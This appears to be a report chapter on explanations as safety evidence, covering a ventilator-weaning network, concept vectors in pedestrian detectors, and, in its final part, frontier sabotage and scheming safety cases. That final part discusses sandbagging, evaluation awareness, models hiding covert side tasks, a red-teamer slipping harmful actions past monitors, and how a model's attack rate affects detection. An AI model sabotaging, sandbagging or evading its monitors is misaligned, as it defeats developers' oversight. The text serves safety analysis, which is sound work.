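Researchers have also turned to formal proof because performance tests cannot cover every input, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Those networks take a few quantities as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can state the properties exactly. Nobody has a comparable formula for "runway" in a camera image, so an explanation might help an engineer find out what a network trained on such images has learned to recognise.

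### Medical devices, functional safety and AMLAS

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats explainability as one part of transparency. In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available", so a manufacturer that cannot explain how its model works can still follow the principles.

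ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the same year on functional safety and AI, covers all industries and imposes no requirements. It classifies AI technologies by how far developers can apply existing safety standards to them, and discusses transparency and explainability among the properties that affect risk. Neither document specifies what an explanation must show to support a safety claim.

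AMLAS, the York guidance on machine learning, is closer to a template for a safety case. It identifies the evidence to produce as a learned component is developed and supplies argument patterns, which are standard goal structures that developers fill in for their own system. Jia and colleagues, most of whom work at York, say that AMLAS and the FDA's proposed framework set good high-level objectives but do not explain in enough detail how to meet them. They propose explanation methods as one way to do so and test the idea on the ventilator case.

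### Predicting when a patient can leave the ventilator

Patients who cannot breathe unaided need a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. If doctors remove the tube (extubation) too early, they may have to reinsert it urgently. If they leave it in too long, the patient has more discomfort and remains at risk of complications such as pneumonia. Jia and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, to train models that predict from 25 features whether a patient will be ready for extubation within the next hour. Their safety requirement is that this prediction is timely.

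They first had to choose a type of model, so they compared six by AUC-ROC, the probability that a model correctly ranks a patient who is ready against one who is not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across its input, scored 0.923, so it would misrank about 8 such pairs in 100. Logistic regression, which people can interpret from its coefficients, scored 0.827 and would misrank about 17. A decision tree scored 0.808.

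Jia and colleagues say developers should prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well, because explanations added afterwards to an opaque model are less accurate. In this case, they judged the performance gap large enough to justify the convolutional network. Opaque models did not all score better, since an ordinary neural network scored only 0.784. The comparison also omits general additive models, which Jia and colleagues list elsewhere as interpretable. If one scored close to 0.923, the case for the convolutional network would weaken.

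#### Tracing a wrong prediction to training cases

The next decision was whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that they needed the tube again within 48 hours. Some of them may have come off the ventilator too early, in which case training on their records would lead the network to predict readiness too early. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without, and found only a slight difference in accuracy. They then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures correctly predicted that the patient should stay intubated, while the other predicted that the patient was ready for extubation.

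To find out which training cases lay behind the wrong prediction, they used influence functions. These estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training case counted slightly more, without training the network again:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training case, $z_{\text{test}}$ is the test case, $L$ is the error that training tries to reduce, and $\hat\theta$ are the trained weights. The two gradients $\nabla_\theta$ measure how each case's error responds to small changes in the weights. $H$ describes how sharply the total training error curves around $\hat\theta$. If the result is positive, counting the training case more heavily in training would make the test prediction worse.

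Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients with failed extubations. Among the most influential failed-extubation patients, more had harmful effects than helpful ones. Jia and colleagues therefore excluded the group and kept the first network.

This is weak support for the decision. Three in 15 is a fifth, so the count suggests a problem only if failed extubations made up clearly less than a fifth of the training data. The analysis also covers only one test patient, whom the researchers chose because the networks' predictions differed. The exclusion is also a drawback in practice. Nobody knows in advance whose extubation will fail, so the network would still be used on such patients on the ward, despite having been trained without them.

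#### Rankings that clinicians can check

To find out what the chosen network relied on, Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, an attribution method. It compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input, and divides the difference in the output among the input features. They averaged the scores over the whole dataset. The five highest-ranked features were:

- the patient's score on a scale of sedation and agitation
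- the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied
- the ventilator's mode
- the peak pressure as the patient breathes in
- the pressure that the ventilator maintains at the end of each breath

Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, as Jia and colleagues expected. Several of the top features match a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators, which begins with the patient being cooperative and free of pain. The researchers also consulted clinicians and concluded that the network had learned a valid clinical association.

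They prefer rankings to extracted rules, partly because clinicians had told researchers they need to know which features drive a prediction. Clinicians also find it easier to agree on which factors matter than on exact rules. In one earlier study, an extracted rule was right on every test case, but individual clinicians might still lack confidence in it.

The third feature on the list, the ventilator's mode, shows how a ranking can reassure people too easily. Clinicians set the mode, and they may change it because they have already decided that the patient is nearly ready. A network that relied on the mode could partly be predicting the clinicians' decision from their preparations for it. Its ranking would look sensible and its test score would be high, but it would add little in a hospital where staff changed modes for other reasons. Averages can also hide a feature that has a strong effect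 in a small group of patients. The researchers would need more than the overall ranking to investigate either possibility. For instance, they could test the network on patients whose mode had not changed.

#### Distance to a different answer

The last explanations in the case are counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient's record that make the network change its prediction. Jia and colleagues take the distance from a record to its counterfactual as a sign of robustness, on the reasoning that a network is harder to fool if more has to change. The quantity of interest is

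$$d(x) = \min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

where $x$ is the original record, $x'$ an altered one, and $f$ the network's decision.

In their example, the network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The program DiCE found three counterfactuals, with scores of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. The smallest changes involved five features. All three counterfactuals lowered the end-of-breath pressure from 10 to 5, changed the ventilator mode, and added a successful trial of breathing without help.

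Jia and colleagues conclude that the prediction is robust for this patient, and say that they would need to examine many more patients to draw a conclusion about the model. But even their conclusion about this patient does not quite follow. A counterfactual found by a search gives only an upper limit on $d(x)$, because the search might have missed a smaller change that also reverses the prediction. A claim of robustness needs a lower limit, which requires a proof or an exhaustive search. The formal methods that Jia and colleagues recommend as a complement could provide that limit, at least for small networks and small changes.

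A large distance is not always desirable either, since the prediction should change when the patient's condition does. Jia and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could help clinicians plan what to do next for a patient. But a counterfactual describes the network's behavior, and lowering the pressure to 5 would not by itself make the woman ready to breathe alone.

### Where the explanations sit in the safety argument

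Jia and colleagues draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the model meets the requirement for timely extubation, and the strategy is to divide the argument by phase of development.

| Phase | Goal | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The data are accurate, complete, balanced and relevant | None in this case study | Undeveloped |
| Choice of model | The choice weighs performance against explainability | AUC-ROC comparison | Supported |
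| Training | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Partly supported; other training choices need evidence |
| Validation | The model performs well | AUC-ROC comparison | Supported |
| Validation | The software is correctly built | None in this case study | Undeveloped |
| Validation | The model is robust | Counterfactuals | Supported for one patient |
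| Validation | The clinical association is valid | Feature ranking, literature and clinicians' review | Supported |

For the counterfactuals and the feature ranking, the argument has one sub-goal that the method was a reasonable choice and another about what the method found. An assessor can therefore accept that the ranking matches clinical knowledge and still dispute whether DeepLIFT ranks features correctly. But the only evidence for the choice of method is written reasons, and Jia and colleagues want agreed ways of evaluating such methods. They cite two studies that compared methods for explaining image networks. Simple gradients passed the checks in the first study but did not stand out in the second.

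They see no role for explanations in technical validation, which checks that the software is correctly built, accurate and reliable, and always gives the same prediction for the same input. Engineers can show this with formal specifications, traceability, test coverage and code analysis. A network that had learned medical nonsense could pass these checks as long as the software ran it correctly. Clinical validation tests whether the output is meaningful for patients, and explanations can help there because clinicians can compare them with their own knowledge.

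Jia and colleagues also do not consider explanations sufficient for a safety case. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. Explanations also describe what a model does without showing that it is right to do so, so clinicians have to judge that. The evidence in the case does not justify using the network on patients, which would often require clinical trials first.

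### Right outputs for the right reasons

The ventilator case supplies a pattern that other safety cases could reuse. Its claim is that a component gives the right outputs for the right reasons, as judged by experts in the field. Written in the same form as the stop-sign argument, it needs three supporting goals:

- Goal: "The component gives right outputs for right reasons."
  - Goal: "It performs well on representative tests."
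  - Goal: "The explanation correctly identifies what its outputs depend on."
  - Goal: "Experts judge that these are the things it should depend on."

The pattern addresses the weakness of test scores that the pedestrian-crossing example showed. A detector that recognises crossings instead of stop signs meets the first goal but, if the explanation is accurate, fails the last. When all three goals hold, an assessor has some reason to expect good results beyond the tests, because features that clinicians know to be relevant in one hospital are likely to be relevant in another. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a network can rely on the right features but combine them badly, which a list of features would not reveal. Experts may also approve a plausible ranking that hides a shortcut, as the ventilator mode might, or reject a sound relationship that medicine has not yet recognised.

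*Explainable AI* (2026) proposes much the same pattern for certifying AI in science and engineering, and compares it to structural inspection. Attribution methods would show whether a system relies on physically meaningful features, and engineers would check the explanations against conservation laws and other established physics. Where such laws exist, they are a firmer standard than expert opinion. Intensive care has few of them, and Jia and colleagues depend on a checklist and the clinicians they consulted.

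The case was also favourable because the network has 25 named inputs and answers one yes-or-no question covered by published clinical guidance. A frontier model has no such list, so the counterpart of this pattern for frontier models concerns whether behavioural tests can be trusted. Even medical scans pose difficulties, because the inputs are pixels and a highlighted region may not correspond to anything a clinician could name. For images, Jia and colleagues suggest asking clinicians to define the relevant concepts in advance, then measuring how much each contributes to the network's prediction.

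## Evidence from concepts found inside perception networks

A pedestrian detector takes pixels as input rather than named measurements like the ventilator network's. From 2020 onwards, researchers at Continental, a German car-parts supplier, and at the carmaker Opel tried to give assessors something comparable to those measurements by looking for concepts such as "head" or "leg" in the middle layers of camera networks. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, defines a concept as a notion that people can describe in natural language. The concepts most useful to assessors are those that the network never outputs, such as body parts in a network that only draws boxes around people.

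### Fitting a direction for "leg"

To test whether its detector represents legs, a carmaker first needs pictures with and without them. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) made theirs from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*. A program searched one detector's activations for recurring patterns and cut out the image patches that caused them. The researchers looked through 30 patterns and kept three, which they labelled "legs", "head" and "torso". To make each training picture, they pasted one to five patches of the same kind onto random noise. The noise keeps out pavements and kerbs, which a classifier might otherwise learn in place of legs, but it also makes the pictures look nothing like a road.

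The next step is to run the pictures through the detector and record the activations in one layer. In a convolutional network these form a grid, with one number per channel at each position in the image. The engineer can keep the whole grid or average over the positions, which leaves one number per channel. A linear classifier then finds weights $v$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$v \cdot a + b > 0$$

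when the activations $a$ come from a picture of legs, and not otherwise. The boundary between the two cases is a flat surface, and $v$ points at right angles to it, towards the "leg" side. This is the concept vector for "leg".

Mikriukov and colleagues fitted each vector on 80 pictures per concept and tested it on 20, using pictures of the other two concepts as examples without legs. They measured the separation with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leg pictures that the classifier finds with the share of its positive classifications that are correct. A high score shows that the layer contains information about legs, but not that the detector uses it.

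### Testing whether a detection depends on the concept

In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced a test of dependence called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. It starts from the sensitivity of the output to the concept:

$$S_v(x) = \nabla_a h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activations for picture $x$, and $h$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the pedestrian score. The gradient $\nabla_a h$ gives the change in the score for a small increase in each activation. If $S_v(x)$ is positive, pushing the activations slightly towards "leg" would raise the pedestrian score. TCAV then takes the share of pictures $X$ of the class for which this is so:

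$$T = \frac{|\{x \in X : S_v(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

As an invented example, take a layer with only two channels, a leg direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and five pictures of pedestrians.

| Picture | Gradient of the pedestrian score | Sensitivity to "leg" |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
| E | (3, −1) | 1.0 |

For picture A the sum is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Four of the five values are positive, so the share is 0.8. The share gives picture B, where the effect is slight, as much weight as picture A. A share of 0.8 also doesn't mean much on its own, because gradients for one class tend to resemble each other, so a direction fitted to random pictures could also have a share far from one half. Testers therefore need to compare the concept with many such directions.

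A gradient also describes only very small changes. If the detector's score for "person" is already near its maximum, slightly strengthening the "leg" concept may hardly change the score, even though removing the legs would lower it sharply. Mikriukov and colleagues describe an alternative by Pfau and colleagues, who move the activations along the concept vector by several amounts and average the change in the output.

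A detector produces many boxes per picture, so Mikriukov and colleagues calculate a sensitivity for each box. If the detector missed a pedestrian, they use the candidate box that best overlaps the person, even though the detector discarded it. An engineer could use this to find out whether a stronger "leg" signal would have raised the missed pedestrian's score.

Other researchers test what a network's output depends on from the outside, by changing the picture. *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection Model Benchmarking* presents a way to measure the relevance of body parts by manipulating the input. Galdi and Giot, in *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, analyse a detector using image changes that are meaningful to people. Such tests can show that the output depends on the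 legs in the picture, for example, but not which layer carries the information.

### A safety argument with concepts in it

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, proposed a place for such evidence in a goal structure. Slightly reworded, the relevant part runs:

- Goal: The network is unlikely to have a systematic fault.
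  - Goal: It performs safely on a representative test set.
  - Goal: It is robust to small changes in the input.
  - Goal: It uses the correct concepts and relations.
    - Goal: It uses the essential concepts.
    - Goal: It applies sensible reasoning to them.

This argument resembles the ventilator argument but uses concepts instead of named inputs. Experts again judge what is sensible. For example, a network that classifies speed-limit signs ought to detect and distinguish digits. Schwalbe and Schels found that existing evidence about a network's internal representation was qualitative, such as pictures of what activates a neuron, and they wanted to use concept vectors to provide quantitative evidence.

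They tried the idea on a small classifier that identified 15 kinds of German traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy. They fitted a vector for each digit on the speed-limit signs and used it to predict where in the image the digit was. The vector had to cover a window of several positions, because the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same. For the digit 3, the best of their training methods reached an average overlap of 0.473 between the predicted and true areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The same method scored 0.094 when they did not first train the vector on a simpler task. A low score may therefore reflect a poor search for the concept rather than its absence from the network.

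The goal in the diagram is that the network *uses* the essential concepts, but the overlap score measures only whether they are present. Schwalbe and Schels mention sensitivity along the vector as a measure of use but report no results for it. In the German dataset, 30 km/h is the only speed limit that contains a 3, so a vector for "3" could be a vector for that whole sign, and the overlap score might not show the difference.

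If an essential concept is missing, Schwalbe and Schels propose enforcing it by adding it as an extra output and training the network further, so that it learns to locate heads as well as pedestrians. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 later listed a similar training measure, "interpretable latent features". Enforcing the concept makes the network more likely to represent heads, but the pedestrian output can still be computed without using them. It also weakens the concept score as evidence, because the score is no longer an independent check once it has been used as a training target.

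### Testing the rule that a head implies a person

Once a network has outputs for "head" and "leg", an engineer can write rules about them. Schwalbe and Schels's examples include "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian" and a rule that detection should not depend on the colour of clothing. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, derive the first kind of rule from the relation between parts and wholes. Because heads belong to people, a network that finds a head should also find a person there.

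The word "usually" calls for degrees of truth, and Mikriukov and colleagues cite later work that checked networks against constraints in fuzzy logic, which allows values between 0 and 1. In one common version, the truth of "if head, then person" is

$$\min(1,\; 1 - h + p)$$

where $h$ is the strength of the head output and $p$ that of the person output at the same place. If the network scores a head at 0.9 and a person at 0.2, the rule is only 0.3 true, and the engineer has a case to investigate. Nobody needs to have labelled the picture, because the rule compares two outputs of the same network. A carmaker could therefore run the check on any amount of unlabelled road video.

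The check misses errors that affect both outputs. In the dark, a network may detect neither the head nor the person, which still satisfies the rule. Such joint failures are likely because both outputs rely on the same earlier layers. The check can also raise false alarms. Lee and colleagues mention people pictured in advertisements on trucks, where a network is correct to detect a head but no pedestrian.

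Schwalbe and Schels also hoped to prove such rules with the kind of solver that researchers used on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Nobody has a formula for "head" in a camera image, but a concept vector lets the solver use a number that the network computes in its place. The proof would cover only that number, so experiments would still have to test whether it is high for real heads and only for them.

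### How much the vectors change from one fit to the next

Anyone who cites a concept vector in a safety case assumes that a second team would find much the same one. In the example of the five invented pictures, a second fit might give the direction (0.28, 0.96). Its cosine similarity to the first direction would be 0.94, where 1 means identical directions. But the sensitivities for pictures B, C and E would change sign, and the share that are positive would drop from 0.8 to 0.6.

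Mikriukov and colleagues tested how much real vectors vary by fitting each one 15 times from different starting conditions, in ten layers of each of three object detectors. They multiplied the average F1 score by the average cosine similarity between fits to get a stability score. With activations averaged over positions, the best layers in the three detectors scored 0.915, 0.882 and 0.909.

Vectors that kept the whole grid of positions were less stable. In the seventh layer that the researchers tested in the object detector YOLOv5, these vectors separated the concepts with an F1 score of 0.94, but the average similarity between fits was only 0.66. Unrelated directions in a space this large would score near zero, so the fits had much in common. Still, an assessor who saw only the F1 score would not know that the direction was uncertain. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60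 pictures per concept and a stability check before any safety-critical use.

The choice of gradient is a second source of instability. The researchers compared sensitivities from the ordinary gradient with those from a smoothed gradient, averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture. Across 2,136 sensitivities in YOLOv5, for 712 boxes and three concepts, the two methods agreed on the sign at least 91% of the time in every layer, and about 98% or more in the deepest. The researchers call the effect minimal, which is fair for a share calculated over hundreds of boxes. But nearly one sensitivity in ten changed sign in the worst layer, which is a lot for an argument about a particular accident.

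Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) compared the three detectors in a companion study, *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*. They ranked test pictures by similarity to each concept vector in a layer, then measured how well the rankings from two networks agreed. The detectors had learned similar concepts at similar relative depths, despite their different designs. A comparison like this could test Hawkins's assumption that a truck's network would suit a car. But agreement between networks cannot show that the shared concepts are the right ones. All three detectors learned from COCO and could share its biases.

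### People detected by their surfboards

Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, looked at what concept vectors respond to in individual pictures. They used an attribution method that passes the score of one detection backwards, layer by layer, dividing it among the activations that contributed. At a chosen layer, they kept only the part that lay along a concept vector and passed that back to the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the picture supplied the concept-related information used for that detection.

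For "wheel", the maps often centred on wheels. But when the researchers sorted pictures by how much the detector used the wheel vector, pictures with similar scores showed wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar vehicles. Motzkus and colleagues suggest that the vectors capture particular views of a wheel more than the general concept. They also found that a vector's accuracy in separating pictures with and without a concept was a poor guide to its quality. A classifier can succeed by using anything that differs between the two sets, including the surroundings. A vector for "leg" might therefore respond to pavement, and a carmaker who found that the detector was highly sensitive to it would wrongly conclude that the detector relied on legs.

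The same method exposed a fault in the detector. Motzkus and colleagues fitted vectors for objects that often appear with people in COCO and tested them on detections of "person". The maps showed that the detector had used surfboards, skis and, in one picture, a stop sign. This is the reverse of the stop-sign detector's pedestrian-crossing shortcut, and the researchers found it in a widely used network without having planted it.

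The result rests on example pictures and does not include a rate, so a carmaker cannot learn from it how often the detector relies on such objects. The researchers checked their maps by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and watching the detection score fall, but the score curves they report are for "eye" and "wheel". A direct test would be to paint out the surfboard and run the detector again. Some use of context is reasonable, since a surfboard standing upright on a beach often has a person beside it. For a car, the concern is that a pedestrian with no familiar object nearby might get too low a score. Engineers can collect pictures of such pedestrians and test the detector on them, which is a sound use of the finding even if the maps are imperfect.

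### Building the concepts into the detector

Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021), researchers at Opel, changed the network's design instead. *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* starts from DO-178C, the aviation software standard, under which each requirement must be traceable to the code. They wanted a detector with parts distinct enough for requirements to be traced to them.

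Their network learns a few reference points, called prototypes, in its last shared layer. It detects a pedestrian where the activations lie close enough to one or more of them. If $d$ is the distance to a prototype, the similarity is

$$s = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + 10^{-4}}$$

so a distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4 and a distance of 1 gives about 0.7. A weighted sum of the similarities decides the outcome. Feifel and colleagues wrote six detailed requirements, such as that confidence scores shall come from an interpretable reasoning process, and traced each to the prototypes and to other trained parameters or source code.

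On CityPersons, a set of street photographs, the version with four prototypes had a miss rate of 13.78%, averaged over several false-alarm levels. A simplified version of the original detector, without prototypes, had a miss rate of 14.90%, though the paper's text also gives 15.52%. The original detector, with the refinements that the simplified version lacks, had a miss rate of 11.00%. Prototypes therefore did no harm in a like-for-like comparison, but the experiment does not show that they would improve the best detector available.

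A more basic problem with using the prototypes as safety evidence is that nobody knows what they represent. Feifel's doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (2025), shows the five pedestrians closest to each prototype and reports that the prototypes' individual characteristics are hard to distinguish. So an expert cannot judge whether "close to prototype 3" is a good reason to detect a person. Feifel and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that produce the activations also remain opaque. They describe their evidence as qualitative and say that a conclusive safety argument needs quantitative evidence.

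Feifel's thesis, defended in December 2025, replaces the prototypes with named vectors for head, torso, arm and leg. Training pulls the activations for each body part towards its vector and pushes the other activations away from it. Feifel compared this detector with one that also learned to mark body parts but had no named vectors, and trained both on computer-generated street scenes. The figures below are percentages for clearly visible pedestrians, and a "ghost" is a false alarm with no pedestrian near it.

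| Measure | Without concept vectors | With concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed within 24 m, allowing 0.1 ghosts per image | 2.26 | 2.06 |
| Missed at 24–48 m, allowing 0.1 ghosts per image | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| Missed within 24 m, allowing 1 false alarm of any kind per image | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| Average miss rate within 24 m on real photographs | 11.74 | 9.98 |
| Overlap of marked and true body parts within 24 m on real photographs | 47.88 | 60.07 |

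The vectors improve detection on generated scenes by one measure and worsen it by others. The clearest gain is on real photographs, which neither detector saw in training. A safety case needs this kind of evidence about conditions outside the training data, but the result comes from an ordinary detection test, so an assessor could accept the improvement without accepting any claim about concepts.

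Feifel also measures the concepts themselves. The detector with concept vectors scores 0.85, and the other 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1 for how tightly activations cluster around the right body part. He argues that these scores are stronger evidence than they would be for an ordinary network, because the designer specified the structure in advance and then confirmed that it had formed. In a statistical test, body parts are also significantly closer to their vectors than the background is. But the test includes only body parts that the network had recognised, and the network recognises a part when its activations are close to the vector, so some of the separation results from this selection.

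Even in this design, finding a concept in the network does not show that the network uses it to detect people. The network identifies body parts by their distance from the named vectors, but it predicts the boxes around people alongside the parts. Feifel notes that simple decision rules make the boxes more plausible, but that no module assembles a pedestrian from the parts, and he leaves building one to future work. To argue that the detector finds people *because* it finds heads and legs, a carmaker would have to suppress the leg information and show that the boxes change as expected.

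### What the list of concepts leaves out

Every argument of this kind starts from a list of concepts that somebody chose. Schwalbe and Schels suggest drawing the list from the concepts engineers need to generate artificial street scenes and from those researchers have found in networks for similar tasks. A list such as head, torso, arm and leg fits most pedestrians, but it fits someone in a long coat behind a pushchair less well. It also leaves out movements that drivers watch for, such as a person turning towards the kerb. Lee and colleagues found that research on concepts had dealt almost entirely with still images and convolutional networks.

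A search without labels can suggest concepts to add, but people still have to interpret what it finds. Mikriukov and colleagues needed only three of the 30 patterns in their stability study. Some of the others repeated the same body parts in other layers. The researchers did not have to explain the rest for their experiment, but anyone claiming in a safety case to know what the detector relies on would have to.

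A concept bottleneck is meant to solve this problem by forcing every decision through a fixed set of concept scores. Lee and colleagues list "leakage" among its known faults, meaning that during training the scores can come to carry other information that improves accuracy. A score labelled "leg" might then also encode the background, and the list of concepts would no longer describe what the decision depends on.

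An incomplete list of concepts weakens some claims more than others. A carmaker can support the claim that its detector uses legs by finding a good vector for legs and testing whether the detector depends on it, whatever else the detector uses. The claim that the detector uses nothing improper is much harder to support. Researchers who search language models for harmful concepts face the same difficulty. Motzkus and colleagues found the surfboards because they had thought to fit a vector for "surfboard". Their method could not have revealed a shortcut that nobody had collected pictures of.

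## What frontier safety cases argue and how their subject differs

A carmaker that checks whether a pedestrian detector represents the concept "leg" wants to know whether the detector recognizes people for acceptable reasons. Developers of frontier models have so far written their safety cases about a different risk, that a model used inside the company, with access to the company's code and computers, could act against its developer's intentions and make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic calls such actions sabotage, while Google DeepMind writes about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend.

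### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4 in October 2025. The top claim is that there is a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Three further claims support it:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
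- On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then considers nine pathways to catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models, and judges how far its evidence and safeguards reduce the risk from each.

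The evidence is almost all behavioural. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, while openly working on a harmless main task. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. For the claim about goals, Anthropic relied on ongoing monitoring and an audit with well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test.

Anthropic says it did not use interpretability tools "in any significant way", so the conclusion would be the same without internal evidence. Anthropic doubts that Opus 4 was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), partly because the model's reliability fits a gradual trend across earlier models. Without similar earlier models, Anthropic would have hoped to rely more on the model's internals.

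Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" because it describes the risk as they see it, without arguing that the risk meets a preset level. The report therefore has no equivalent of the tolerable miss rate in the stop-sign argument. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Both agreed with its assessment of the risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

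### The reports of 2026

In its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it does not believe that the model has dangerous coherent goals or that it can deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but suggested further analysis in places.

In the other report, Anthropic writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement from them alone, and compares this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people. But it still used some internal evidence. Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model. Anthropic also ran most of its important evaluations both with and without steering meant to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being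 tested.

Anthropic thinks the investigation would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts, but not goals that appear only in contexts the researchers did not study. Ordinary use is also good at exposing widely active goals, so the two kinds of evidence overlap. Without the investigation and the steering, Anthropic's data from real use and the model's poor record at covert tasks would still support the same conclusion, with less confidence. Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 18% of SHADE-Arena attempts when a monitor could read its reasoning.

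Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its top claim is that the risk is very low but higher than for previous models. That claim depends on the judgements that the model would probably not pursue any of six harmful pathways and that monitoring and security would limit the damage if it did.

Evaluation awareness could undermine the first judgement, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic addresses this mainly with data from its staff's everyday use of the model, which involves no staged scenarios. Secondarily, it relies on steering for extreme or hostile situations that staff seldom create. Anthropic has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal bad behaviour in those situations, and it did not use steering in its most realistic test setups.

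If Anthropic removed the steering results, its claims about extreme situations would depend on audits that the model might recognise as tests. The top claim would probably still hold, since the six pathways concern work inside Anthropic, where the everyday data apply. Anthropic's summary of the factors that reduce the risk from each pathway also includes no interpretability evidence. But the need for such evidence had grown, because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in capability than earlier releases and Anthropic therefore gave less weight to comparisons with previous models. Those comparisons had helped it do without internal evidence in 2025.

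The judgement about monitoring has weaknesses too. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get harmful actions past Anthropic's monitors, and the best strategy went almost entirely undetected. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview unlikely to find such strategies without inside knowledge. It also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which gives the monitors another chance. Suppose the model has $n$ good opportunities and attacks at each with probability $p$, independently. The chance of exactly one attack is

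$$P(Y = 1) = np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The probability of exactly one attack is highest when $p = 1/n$, where it is about 37% for large $n$. Anthropic correctly points out that the other outcomes, no attack or at least two, are together more likely, but more than half of the remaining 63% is the chance of no attack. If the model does attack, the chance of a second attack is only about 42%. Anthropic's argument therefore also needs its premise that the model could not tune its attack rate so well, and Anthropic supports that premise with behavioural tests. Sandbagging on those tests would weaken both judgements.

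In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It cited recent cybersecurity incidents rather than a finding about a model's internals.

### DeepMind's argument from inability

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which spares them the harder task of showing that its aims are good. Six outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Let $H$ mean that a misaligned model causes severe harm, $S$ that it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and $A$ that it has enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. The argument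 as the reviewers describe it is then

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The argument is logically valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. DeepMind supports the first premise with published literature and threat modelling, and the second with evaluations on proxy tasks. In this account, neither premise uses evidence from the model's internals, so the conclusion does not depend on it. Such evidence could help support the second premise, because a model that deliberately failed the stealth tests would make that premise look true even if it were false.

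The reviewers focus on the first premise. DeepMind reasons that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

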